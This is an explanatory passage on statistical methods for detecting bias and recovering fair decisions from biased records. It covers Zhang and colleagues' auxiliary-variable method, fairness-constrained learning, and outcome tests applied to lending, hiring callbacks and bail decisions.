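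The assumptions have testable consequences. At each file strength, the advantaged group's approval rate must be at least as high as the disadvantaged group's. File strength must also affect approval in both groups, and in the same direction. The bank's record meets all of these conditions. If a record fails any of them, at least one assumption is false.

A record can pass every check even when the assumptions are false. Suppose another bank approved 20% of disadvantaged applicants with weaker files and 50% of those with stronger files, while the rates for advantaged applicants were 40% and 55%. This record passes, but the formula gives fair rates of about 14% and 36%. Disadvantaged applicants got loans at higher rates than these, so some undeserving applicants in that group must have been approved, which contradicts one-way bias. An analyst should therefore also check that the recovered α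 and β lie between 0 and 1. Officers who broke the assumptions could still produce a record that passes this check, and Zhang and colleagues recommend calculating how the answer would change if the assumptions were broken.

For departures from one-way bias, let δ₀ be the share of undeserving disadvantaged applicants whom officers approve, and δ₁ the share of deserving advantaged applicants whom they refuse. If the analyst supplies both numbers, the fair rates are

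τ_z = (μ₀z − δ₀) × G / [M − δ₀G − δ₁(μ₀₁ − μ₀₀)]

where z is 0 for weaker files and 1 for stronger ones.

A bank may also think that disadvantaged applicants should receive some extra support. Let κ₀ and κ₁ be the amounts by which the advantaged group's fair rate exceeds the disadvantaged group's for weaker and stronger files. Both are negative if the support goes to the disadvantaged group. The disadvantaged group's fair rate is then

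μ₀z × [G + κ₀(1 − μ₁₁) − κ₁(1 − μ₁₀)] / M

and adding κ_z gives the advantaged group's.

Finally, bias may change with file strength. Let 1 + ζ₀ be the approval rate of deserving disadvantaged applicants with stronger files divided by that of deserving disadvantaged applicants with weaker files. Let 1 + ζ₁ be the same ratio for the refusal rates of undeserving advantaged applicants. Then

τ₀ = (1 + ζ₀) × μ₀₀ × [G + ζ₁(1 − μ₁₀)] / [(1 + ζ₁)μ₀₁(1 − μ₁₀) − (1 + ζ₀)μ₀₀(1 − μ₁₁)]

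For τ₁, the analyst replaces (1 + ζ₀)μ₀₀ at the start by μ₀₁. Applied to the bank, the formulas give these results:

| What the officers or the bank did | Fair rate, weaker files | Fair rate, stronger files |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 30% | 60% |
| Officers approved 5% of undeserving disadvantaged applicants | 24% | 56% |
| Officers refused 5% of deserving advantaged applicants | 32% | 64% |
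| The bank's standard gives disadvantaged applicants 5 extra points | 31.5% disadvantaged, 26.5% advantaged | 63% disadvantaged, 58% advantaged |
| Deserving disadvantaged applicants were 16% likelier to be approved if their files were stronger | 37% | 64% |

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as robust to mild or moderate departures from one-way bias, because the error grows roughly in proportion to the departure:

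error in τ_z ≈ δ₀(1 − τ_z)/(1 − α) − δ₁τ_z/(1 − β)

A proportional effect is not always small. Approving one in twenty undeserving disadvantaged applicants lowers a fair rate of 30% by 6 points. The last row of the table is more troubling because its fair rates are the same as those of the discrimination-only reading. A fairly small dependence of bias on file strength is therefore enough to turn one account of the bank into another.

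### Officers who set a higher bar

In many organisations, bias probably depends on the strength of the file. Suppose applicants deserve a loan if they score at least 60, and officers apply that threshold to the advantaged group but require 70 from the disadvantaged group. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 80 for weaker files and from 20 to 100 for stronger ones. The officers refuse half of the deserving disadvantaged applicants with weaker files, whose scores run from 60 to 80, but only a quarter of those with stronger files, whose scores run from 60 to 100.

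The fair rates are 25% and 50%. The officers approve advantaged applicants at these rates and disadvantaged ones at 12.5% and 37.5%. This record passes every check above, including the one on α and β, yet the formula gives fair rates of 14% and 43%. It also gives rates of 12.5% for both discrimination and favouritism, although the officers favoured nobody.

A higher bar is a familiar form of bias. Valera and colleagues used one to model judges, and Bohren and colleagues used one to model employers. Legast and colleagues create biased labels in a similar way, by subtracting points from disadvantaged students' grades, adding random noise and then applying the usual pass mark. Most of the students who lose their pass were close to the mark. An analyst who suspects this kind of bias needs an auxiliary variable that is unrelated to how far people clear the bar, so a general measure of quality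 is a poor candidate.

### Estimating the rule from real records

With many features, τ₀, τ₁, α and β each become a function of X. Zhang and colleagues choose the four functions that make the recorded decisions most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. They build each function from powers and products of the features, and allow more terms as the number of records grows. They also keep every value between 0 and 1. This limit prevents chance from producing impossible values, but it can also hide those caused by a false assumption, so an analyst should also check the unconstrained formula.

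The estimate is sensitive to sampling error if Z only slightly affects merit. Suppose the bank's fair rates were 30% and 33% instead of 30% and 60%, with α and β unchanged. Its officers would approve 19.8% of disadvantaged applicants with stronger files. If sampling error raised that figure by one percentage point, the formula would give a fair rate of 22% for weaker files instead of 30%. In the original example, the same error changes the estimate only from 30% to 29%.

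Zhang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known fair decisions, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with a favourable decision above one with an unfavourable decision. Guessing scores 0.5. With 2,000 people and all assumptions true, the average results were:

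| Method | AUC for fair decisions | AUC for observed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.803 | 0.603 |
| Reweighting | 0.789 | 0.671 |
| Predicting D without using group | 0.757 | 0.624 |
| Predicting D, with no causal effect of group allowed | 0.724 | 0.622 |
| Predicting D from everything | 0.604 | 0.768 |

The model that best predicted the observed decisions was the worst at predicting the fair ones, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues' method did much better than plain prediction but only slightly better than reweighting, which needs no auxiliary variable. When the simulated officers made 10% errors in the directions that the assumption of one-way bias rules out, Zhang and colleagues' method scored 0.776 and reweighting scored 0.767.

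Estimates of how often officers were wrong were more sensitive to violations of the assumptions. When the assumptions held, the 95% confidence interval contained the true share of unfair decisions in 95.4% of simulations, close to the expected 95%. This coverage fell to 93.8% with forbidden errors of 5% and to 85.1% with errors of 10%. Doubling the number of people in the 10% case lowered coverage to 83.6%, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. The simulations show that the estimator works when its assumptions are true or nearly true, but they cannot show that any real employer or bank satisfies them.

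### Résumés with randomly assigned names

Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to an experiment published in 2004 by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered newspaper job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a name that sounded either white or Black. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications between the groups cannot explain the gap of 3.2 percentage points.

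The re-analysis treats a callback as the favourable decision and the name as a proxy for group. The auxiliary variable is résumé quality. Bertrand and Mullainathan had divided the résumés into high and low quality, adding experience, honours or skills suited to the job to the high-quality ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.61% of all decisions were unfair (95% confidence interval 0.85% to 2.36%).

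The auxiliary variable contributes almost nothing to that figure. Take résumés with the same features, and let τ be the fair callback rate for them. Under the fairness and one-way assumptions, employers wrongly rejected a share τ − μ₀ of those with Black-sounding names and wrongly called back a share μ₁ − τ of those with white-sounding names. Half of the résumés had each kind of name, so the share of unfair decisions is

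½(τ − μ₀) + ½(μ₁ − τ) = ½(μ₁ − μ₀)

The fair rate cancels out. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of features, so the result also holds for the experiment as a whole. Half of the raw gap of 3.20 points is 1.60 points. The confidence interval for the raw gap runs from 1.68 to 4.73 points, and halving those endpoints gives almost exactly the interval that Zhang and colleagues report.

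The gap amounts to about 78 mistaken decisions, or more if employers also made mistakes in the directions that the assumption of one-way bias rules out. As at the bank, this number does not depend on how many of the mistakes were discrimination and how many were favouritism. Résumé quality matters only for dividing the mistakes between the groups, and so for deciding which applicants should have had a callback.

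Discrimination makes up most of Zhang and colleagues' division. They estimate that β was close to zero for nearly everyone, and that α was near zero for many applicants but around 60% for a cluster of 100 to 200, nearly all of whom had applied to be sales representatives. They suggest that jobs with a lot of customer contact leave more room for discrimination. This is worth investigating, but it depends on résumé quality being a valid auxiliary variable.

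The argument for this assumption is that employers never saw the quality label, so it could not have influenced their bias. But employers did see the experience, honours and skills that made a résumé high-quality. The analysis controls for twelve other features, including most of these. If the twelve features captured everything that quality changed, the label would add no information about what an applicant deserved and would be useless as an auxiliary variable. If they missed something, employers could still see it, and it may have affected how they treated applicants with Black-sounding names, as it would if they set a higher bar for Black applicants.

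The assumption of one-way bias is also fragile when callbacks are so rare. Suppose employers called back 1% of the undeserving applicants with Black-sounding names, perhaps because few people applied. Those callbacks would be about a seventh of all callbacks to applicants with Black-sounding names, and the method would count them all as deserved. Zhang and colleagues report that mild or moderate departures from their assumptions changed their estimates little, while severe ones could change them substantially.

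The choice of method greatly affects individual applicants. Zhang and colleagues had each method select the same number of résumés as the employers did. Among the résumés with Black-sounding names that their own method selected, plain prediction of the employers' decisions rejected 65% and reweighting rejected 51%. Nobody knows which of these applicants deserved a callback, so these figures can't establish which method is right.

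### Dividing the mistakes by assumption

Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, dealt with the same problem of division more simply. They used an experiment in which researchers had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The researchers had made the résumés comparable, so Sariola and colleagues treated equal callback rates as fair and changed labels until the rates were equal.

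To choose which labels to change, they trained a model to predict callbacks and estimated how much being young raised each applicant's chances. They then took a callback from the young applicant who seemed to owe the most to age, gave one to an older applicant, and repeated the exchange. (The published algorithm picks the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, although the reasoning behind it calls for the largest. This may be a misprint.)

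Exchanging labels one for one assumes that employers made equally many mistakes in each group. On the published counts, equalising the callback rates this way takes about 408 changes in each group, or 816 in all. If employers had only discriminated against older applicants, they would have wrongly rejected about 1,186 of them. If they had only favoured the young, they would have wrongly called back about 622 young applicants. The total number of mistakes depends on how they are divided between the groups because the experiment had nearly twice as many older applicants as young ones.

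Sariola and colleagues used the corrected labels to test a common remedy: deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. They measured bias as the difference between the groups' false positive rates, where a false positive is an applicant labelled as a rejection whom the model would call back. A model trained this way seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 points when tested on the original labels, but favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points when tested on the corrected ones. Correcting the training labels too reduced the difference to 1.7 points, but the training and test labels then came from the same procedure, so they were likely to agree. The reversal is another example of biased test labels misleading an analyst. It is weaker evidence for this correction because, as Sariola and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how qualified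 the applicants really were.

### Recovering the best model with a fairness constraint

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask when a model trained on the biased record under a fairness constraint is the most accurate model of the fair decisions, without estimating the bias. They assume that both groups contain the same share of deserving people, and that even the best model gets a share η of cases wrong in each group. They also assume that officers judge the advantaged group correctly but refuse a share α of the deserving people in the disadvantaged group, regardless of their features.

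Suppose η is zero and each group has 100 applicants, 50 of whom deserve a loan. The officers approve all 50 deserving advantaged applicants but only 20 of the 50 deserving disadvantaged ones. A model trained without constraints will refuse the entire disadvantaged group. It cannot distinguish between the 50 deserving applicants, and refusing them all produces 20 mismatches with the record, while approving them all would produce 30.

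Equal opportunity prevents this. On this record, it requires the model to approve the same share of the people whom officers approved in each group. A model that refuses the whole disadvantaged group must therefore refuse the whole advantaged group too, and it then differs from the record in 70 cases. The model that approves exactly the deserving applicants differs in only 30. It also satisfies the constraint, since it approves everyone the officers approved, so it fits the record best under the constraint.

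Equalised odds would exclude this best model because it also requires a model to approve the same share of recorded refusals in each group. The best model approves none of the 50 recorded refusals in the advantaged group but 30 of the 80 in the disadvantaged group, because those 30 people deserved loans and the officers refused them by mistake.

Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best model from this kind of label bias if

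(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2α) − η] > 0

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population. Otherwise, refusing everybody fits the record at least as well. The condition is easier to meet when the disadvantaged group is small, because the correctly labelled advantaged group then has more influence on the model. A second inequality applies if some people are also missing from the record. Both hold for any α below 100% if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter.

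Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, but their counterexample depends on missing people. If half of the deserving disadvantaged applicants never appear in the record, 25 deserving and 50 undeserving ones remain. The best model approves a third of these people but half of the advantaged group, so it violates demographic parity. When the labels are wrong but nobody is missing, the best model approves 50 of the 100 applicants in each group, which satisfies demographic parity. In the example above, demographic parity then recovers the best model just as equal opportunity does, although Blum and Stangl list demographic parity as inadequate in this case too.

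Reweighting can correct for biased refusals or missing records alone, but not always for both together. Suppose 20 of 80 disadvantaged applicants deserve a loan, the same share as in the advantaged group. Officers refuse 10 of those 20, and 40 of the 60 undeserving applicants are missing from the record. The record then shows 10 approvals among 40 people, or 25%, the same rate as in the advantaged group. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, even though officers refused half of the deserving disadvantaged applicants.

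Blum and Stangl's assumptions about bias are stricter than Zhang and colleagues'. They exclude favouritism and hold α constant across all deserving disadvantaged people, so every feature would qualify as an auxiliary variable. But they allow the best model to use different criteria for each group, which the fairness assumption forbids. Their results are purely theoretical and assume unlimited data.

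### Tests against known fair decisions

Adriaensen and colleagues also take the bias from outside the record, by having the analyst supply the error rates for each group in advance. Their program uses these rates to convert the network's estimate of the probability that a person deserves a favourable decision into the probability of a favourable observed decision. The conversion relies on the same relation between fair and observed decisions that Zhang and colleagues start from. Training adjusts the network until the converted probabilities fit the record. The analyst then discards the program and uses the network's own estimates. The method needs neither one-way bias nor an auxiliary variable.

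The supplied numbers need not be exact. In one experiment with artificial data, Adriaensen and colleagues set the true probability of bias at 30% and varied the value given to the program. Accuracy was highest at 30% and fell only slightly for nearby values. The groups differed in actual merit, and the new method preserved that difference, whereas the rival methods were designed to remove it.

However, artificial data can make a method look better than it is. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, points out that researchers often create bias by flipping labels in the disadvantaged group at random, although real discrimination also depends on a person's other characteristics. Researchers may also build the same assumptions into the data and the method, which makes good results unsurprising. Blum and Stangl's model of bias is open to the first objection, and Zhang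 and colleagues' simulation is open to the second.

The student data from Lenders and Calders have the advantage of including both biased predictions made by people and the students' real exam results. Adriaensen and colleagues trained their network on the biased predictions, assuming that boys and girls were equally likely to deserve a pass and that the bias probabilities were known. On the real exam results, their method had a higher F1 score than the other corrective methods. (F1 combines the share of predicted passes that are correct with the share of actual passes that were predicted.) It still did much worse than a network trained on the exam results, probably because the participants' predictions contained other biases that their method did not model.

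Two simpler programs had higher F1 scores than the full program. One assumed that participants never predicted a pass for a student who had failed, and the other assumed that they were always right about girls. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest that the full program's numbers were unreliable because the chance of an undeserved pass had to be estimated from only the 67 girls and 82 boys who had failed the exam. A restriction like one-way bias may therefore be useful even where it is false, if the alternative is to estimate an error rate from very few cases.

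Legast and colleagues tested eight corrective methods on their artificially biased student records and found that a method's success depended on the type of bias. For instance, when weaker members of the disadvantaged group were missing from the test data, the groups' approval rates looked more equal than they would have been among all the students. An analyst with only that record would see little sign of a problem and would need another way to find out who was missing.

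## Checking decisions against later outcomes

The methods described so far recover a fair rule by making assumptions about merit or the form of the bias. An analyst who knows what happened after the decisions can use that evidence instead. If a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, repayment is a standard that does not depend on its officers' opinions.

The economist Gary Becker proposed the best-known check of this kind, the outcome test, in work that began in 1957. He reasoned that bias costs money. Suppose a bank lends to advantaged applicants who are at least 80% likely to repay but requires 90% from disadvantaged ones. It then refuses disadvantaged applicants who are 85% likely to repay while lending to some advantaged applicants who are less likely to. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, explain that someone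 who discriminates in this way acts as if willing to pay to do so. Among the marginal borrowers, whom the bank only just accepted, 90% of the disadvantaged repay compared with 80% of the advantaged, which reveals the double standard.

The test has a clear advantage over comparing approval rates. If officers relied on a reference letter that nobody recorded, the letter's effect on approval rates may look like bias. Repayment reflects how reliable borrowers were, even when the file leaves out the evidence for it.

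### Averages and marginal cases

Records seldom show which borrowers or defendants were marginal, so analysts often compare the average outcomes of everyone who received a favourable decision. This can produce a false alarm. Suppose a judge releases every defendant whose risk of failure is below 50%, where failure means missing a court date or a new arrest. In one group, half of the defendants have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 40%. In the other, half have a risk of 30% and half have a risk of 40%. The judge releases all of them, and the failure rates are:

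first group: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

second group: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 40% = 35%

An analyst who compares these averages will conclude that the judge held the first group to a stricter standard, although the judge applied the same rule to everyone. The riskiest people released have a risk of 40% in both groups. The gap between the averages comes entirely from people well below the cut-off, which is why economists call the problem infra-marginality.

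Averages can also misidentify which group is treated more harshly. Suppose the judge lowers the cut-off to 35% for the second group only, and so detains its defendants with a 40% risk. The second group's failure rate falls to 30%, which is still above the first group's 25%. The averages still suggest that the judge is harsher towards the first group, although the judge is harsher towards the second.

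Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that this happens in practice as well as in theory. They examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina with a model that estimates the cut-offs and the spread of risks together. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, object that such estimates depend on the exact form of the model, which the data alone cannot determine.

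### Outcomes that nobody sees

Selective labels cause a further problem, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied 595,186 cases that came before 268 New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. Their published rates imply this breakdown, in which misconduct means missing a court date or a new arrest:

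| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 56.3% | 46.4% |
| Released, misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 23.3% | 30.5% |

If none of the detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct, the risk for Black defendants as a whole was 23.1%. If all of them would have, it was 53.6%. The range for white defendants is 20.4% to 43.7%. Because the ranges overlap, the records do not show which group had the higher risk.

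Predicting the missing outcomes from those of released defendants is accurate only if released and detained people with the same file have the same risk. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but the judge talks to each one and correctly senses that 50 have a risk of 20% and the other 50 a risk of 60%. The judge releases the safer 50, and 10 of them fail. A model trained on those 50 will predict a risk of 20% for the detained 50 too, and the judge will seem to have detained them for no reason. If judges have such unrecorded information more often about one group, the predictions will be further off for that group, and any comparison between the groups will be wrong.

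### Extrapolating from lenient judges

Arnold and colleagues define discrimination as a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. To measure it, they need only one unknown number for each group, the share of all its defendants who would commit misconduct if released. This lets them avoid predicting any individual's outcome.

A judge who released everybody would reveal that share. New York has no such judge, but it assigns judges to court sessions by rotation, so judges who work in the same court at the same time see similar defendants. Differences in their results therefore come from their decisions. For each judge and group, Arnold and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among released defendants against the release rate. Misconduct tended to rise with leniency, as one would expect if lenient judges release riskier people.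 They then fitted a curve to the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%:

| Type of curve | White risk | Black risk | Share of the release gap due to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 79% |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 79% |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 62% |

They used the local linear curve, the most flexible of the three, for their main estimate. With its two risks, the breakdown above gives release rates for people who would have behaved alike:

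- White defendants who would not commit misconduct: 56.3/65.4 = 86%
- Black defendants who would not commit misconduct: 46.4/56.4 = 82%
- White defendants who would commit misconduct: 20.4/34.6 = 59%
- Black defendants who would commit misconduct: 23.1/43.6 = 53%

The release gap is about 4 points among defendants who would not commit misconduct and 6 among those who would. About 39% of all defendants would commit misconduct, so the weighted average is roughly 4.7 points, out of a raw gap of 7.2. Arnold and colleagues do this calculation for each judge and adjust for court and time. They attribute 4.2 points of the 6.8-point adjusted gap (62%) to discrimination and the rest to differences in risk. They also estimate that 87% of the judges discriminated against Black defendants.

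The finding of discrimination does not depend heavily on the extrapolation. If white risk is 34.6%, Black risk would have to be 51.6% for the discrimination to disappear, which is close to the highest figure the records allow. An analyst can also bound a group's risk without fitting a curve. If a judge releases 90% of a group and 30% of those released commit misconduct, then 27% of the group is known to be risky and the risk of the 10% detained is unknown, so the group's risk lies between 27% and 37%. Bounds of this kind, at a release rate of 90%, put the discrimination between 4 and 7 points.

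The method still needs several assumptions:

- Judges in the same court and period see comparable defendants. Tests of this did not reject it, though the result for Black defendants was fairly close (p = 0.10).
- A judge affects misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. No test can establish this.
- The fitted curve continues up to 100%. Arnold and colleagues checked this with predicted misconduct, which they could calculate for detained defendants too, and the curves came close to the true averages.
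- The adjustment for court and time works in the same way for every judge and both groups. Looser versions gave similar results.
- The risk of misconduct is the only legitimate reason to detain someone.

The assumption about legitimate reasons replaces an assumed fair decision and leads to a demanding standard. Suppose a judge again releases everyone with a risk below 50%. One group is half 10% and half 40%, as before, and the other is now half 30% and half 60%. The judge releases everyone in the first group. In the second, 55 of every 100 people would behave, but 20 of them are in the 60% half, so the judge releases only 35 of the 55, or 64%. Well-behaved people in the second group are therefore released much less often, even though the judge applies the same rule to both groups and the predictions are accurate.

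Arnold and colleagues count this as discrimination because they base their measure on the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns a practice's effects rather than its intent. Becker's test would find no discrimination by the same judge if it compared truly marginal cases. Arnold and colleagues also used a more detailed model of the judges and found evidence of both accurate statistical discrimination and racial bias in the narrower sense.

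### What marginal cases can show

Random assignment also helps to find the marginal cases that Becker's test requires. Suppose a strict and a lenient judge each see 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, plus some others:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Extra people released |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 70 released, 14 fail | 80 released, 18 fail | 10, of whom 4 fail (40%) |
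| Black defendants | 60 released, 15 fail | 70 released, 18 fail | 10, of whom 3 fail (30%) |

Black defendants have the higher failure rate on average under both judges, but marginal Black defendants have the lower rate, so the judges were stricter with Black defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2017), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, used randomly assigned judges in this way in Miami and Philadelphia. They found bias against Black defendants among both Black and white judges, and considerably more among inexperienced and part-time judges. They think the judges mispredicted risk because of race and were not simply prejudiced.

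Canay and colleagues argue that even perfect knowledge of the marginal cases may not reveal bias. A judge may reasonably consider more than risk, such as whether detention would leave children without a parent. Suppose a judge of either race's defendants accepts a risk of up to 50% for parents and 30% for everyone else. Parents may be equally common in both groups but not at the margin. If parents make up 80% of the marginal white defendants and 20% of the marginal Black ones, the marginal failure rates are:

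white: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%

Black: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 30% = 34%

The test indicates bias against Black defendants, although the judge treats parents of both races alike and non-parents of both races alike. Canay and colleagues prove that the test can also find no bias in a biased judge, or indicate bias against the wrong group. They show that it is valid if the judge's cut-off depends only on the judge, the defendant's race and characteristics the analyst can also see. A judge who gave weight to an unrecorded family situation would violate this condition.

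Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, replied to an earlier draft with a different definition of bias. Hull calls a judge unbiased if an observer could explain the decisions as applying one cut-off for everybody to accurate predictions of misconduct, based on race and any other information. A difference between marginal failure rates rules out that explanation whatever the judge knew, so it shows bias in Hull's sense without the restriction that Canay and colleagues require.

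Hull also objects that Canay and colleagues' definition depends on listing the information a judge has, which may be impossible when judges draw on impressions from a short hearing. A judge passes Hull's test by predicting accurately from some of the facts and applying one cut-off, even if the judge overlooks the other facts. The same test may be uninformative under Canay and colleagues' analysis.

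The judge who spares parents is biased under Hull's definition but not under Canay and colleagues'. Hull's result is useful to a court system that wants judges to consider only misconduct, because it shows that they are also considering other things. But those other things may have nothing to do with race, so "racial bias" is a strong term for considering them. An analyst who wants to claim that a judge holds Black defendants to a higher standard still needs Canay and colleagues' condition or a similar one.

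Hull adds that the pattern of marginal risks can help to explain the decisions. If the judge ranks people accurately, each further group released should be riskier than the last. If marginal risk does not rise, the judge is either mispredicting misconduct or pursuing some other aim. If it does rise but differs by race at the cut-off, the decisions are consistent with accurate prediction and a preference for one race, but mistaken beliefs can produce the same decisions, as they could for the employers in Bohren and colleagues' model.

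Marginal tests can also miss unequal treatment. Hull describes a study of Texas traffic stops in which troopers seemed to search drivers almost at random but searched minority drivers more often. Suppose 30% of drivers in each group carry contraband, and troopers search 2% of one group and 4% of the other at random. Every search, including the marginal ones, has a 30% chance of finding contraband, so the test doesn't detect the unequal treatment.

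### Requiring two tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel's test uses only each group's rate of favourable decisions and the success rate among the people who received them, so it needs neither marginal cases nor random assignment. In lending, the test indicates discrimination against a group if its members get loans less often and those who get them repay more often. If only one of these is true, the test is inconclusive.

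The two signs are informative together because a difference in risk between groups can usually explain only one of them. Suppose a bank does not hold women to a higher standard than men. If women are generally at least as likely to repay, the bank will approve at least as large a share of them. If they are generally less likely to repay, those who get loans will on average repay no more often than men who get loans. A lower approval rate and better repayment can therefore occur together only if women face a higher standard.

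This argument assumes that if all applicants are lined up from least to most likely to repay, the proportion of women either never falls or never rises along the line. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. It can fail if lenders find one group much easier to assess. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank with a single cut-off approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and 62% of borrowers in the first group and 67% in the second repay. The test wrongly finds discrimination because the bank is better at separating good applicants from bad ones in the second group.

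Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption with data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions, and found that it approximately held in all four. In simulations based on these data, the test was nearly always right when it found discrimination. However, selective labels may have affected the check too, because it relies partly on outcomes that exist only for selected people.

In a 2024 preprint, Gaebler and Goel then applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. Being searched is unfavourable, so here the signs of discrimination against a group are that its members are searched more often and that those searches find contraband less often. They reported discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, with inconclusive results for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third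 of the agencies discriminated against white people relative to Black people, which they consider implausible in light of other research on policing.

Because its data requirements are so weak, the test often gives no answer, and it never measures how much discrimination there is. It would be inconclusive for New York's bail records. Judges released 69.5% of Black defendants and 76.7% of white ones, but 67% of the released Black defendants avoided misconduct, compared with 73% of the white ones. Arnold and colleagues could find discrimination there only because judges were randomly assigned to cases and the study used a broader definition of discrimination.

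### Bounds that hold for any missing outcomes

An organisation may want to know whether it could replace its algorithm with a fairer one that is just as accurate. In American employment law, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* examines when an analyst with missing outcome data can tell whether a fairer, equally accurate algorithm exists. It compares algorithms on their error rate in each of two groups and on the gap in favourable decisions between the groups. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one.

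Missing outcomes make an algorithm's error rate uncertain, but we may still be able to tell which of two algorithms makes fewer errors. Suppose a bank lent to 60 of 100 applicants and refused 40. Its current algorithm refuses the same 40 and misclassifies 12 of the 60 borrowers. It makes 12 errors if none of the 40 would have repaid and 52 if all of them would have. An alternative that also refuses the 40 but misclassifies 9 borrowers makes between 9 and 49 errors. The ranges overlap, but the alternative always makes three fewer errors because both algorithms make the same mistakes about the 40.

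The general method therefore takes each possible set of missing outcomes in turn and assesses all the algorithms under it. If the present algorithm is never on the frontier, the analyst can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. This result requires no assumption about how the bank chose its borrowers. The method measures accuracy by the outcome and fairness by equal approval rates, instead of using a fair decision as the baseline.

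If the present algorithm could be on the frontier under some set of missing outcomes, the analyst learns less. To find a single frontier, the analyst must then assume that people with the same recorded features have the same risk whether or not they received a loan. Borrowers can then be given extra weight to represent similar people who were refused. If the bank lent to one in four applicants of one kind, each of those borrowers counts four times. This assumption failed for the judge who talked to defendants. The weighting also requires the bank to have lent to some applicants of every kind. The October 2026 draft develops the theory but does not yet include empirical applications.

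### A small set of trusted decisions

Some decisions have no clear outcome, and sometimes the outcome comes too late. An organisation can then ask a trusted panel to decide a few cases carefully and use its answers, known as gold-standard labels, as the fair decisions. However, the panel may never have seen the cases that the organisation's own staff decided.

Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias*, connect the two sets of cases with a model. Suppose a recruiter has judged 5,000 applications and a panel of senior colleagues has judged 200 different ones. The method works roughly as follows:

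1. Train a model to copy the recruiter's decisions. It will also copy much of the recruiter's bias.
2. Adjust the model so that its errors in copying the recruiter do not favour either group. Otherwise, bias from the training would look like bias in the recruiter.
3. Compare the model's decisions with the panel's, and attribute any remaining difference between the groups' error rates to the recruiter.

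The adjustment is a fairness requirement measured against the recruiter's own decisions. Wachter and colleagues criticise such requirements for preserving the bias in the record, but here the requirement is meant to preserve that bias.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or outperformed the alternatives across several kinds of data and bias. One alternative treats the average of many people's decisions as correct, which fails if those people share a prejudice. But a small set of cases decided by the panel limits what any method can detect. Suppose the panel approves 50 women and 50 men, and the model rejects 30% of those women and 15% of those men. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points, so chance could explain it.

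The method also assumes that the panel is right. Dong and colleagues suggest giving its members more time and better conditions for discussion, and they accept that a universal, unbiased standard may not exist. The panel's labels may instead represent the organisation's own goals and values. The organisation then trusts a few people instead of making an assumption about every applicant, but others can at least reread the same 200 files and question the panel's labels.

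### Outcomes with a bias of their own

Every method that relies on outcomes assumes that a recorded outcome means the same thing in each group. Arrests may not meet this assumption, because police may arrest one group more often than another for the same crime, as Yeom and Tschantz noted. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that there are reliable figures on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes.

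Unequal policing can hide the discrimination that an outcome test is meant to find. Suppose a judge is stricter with Black defendants, so that 40% of marginal white defendants commit a new crime after release but only 30% of marginal Black defendants do. If police arrest half of the white reoffenders and two thirds of the Black reoffenders, both groups will have a rearrest rate of 20%, and the judge will appear unbiased.

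Heavier policing could also explain part of the difference in risk that Arnold and colleagues subtract from the release gap. They acknowledge that their measure holds such earlier discrimination fixed and isolates what bail judges add. New York law requires judges to consider only whether a defendant will return to court, and the main finding was similar under other definitions of misconduct. Missed court dates depend less directly on policing than arrests do, although illness, work and transport can affect them.

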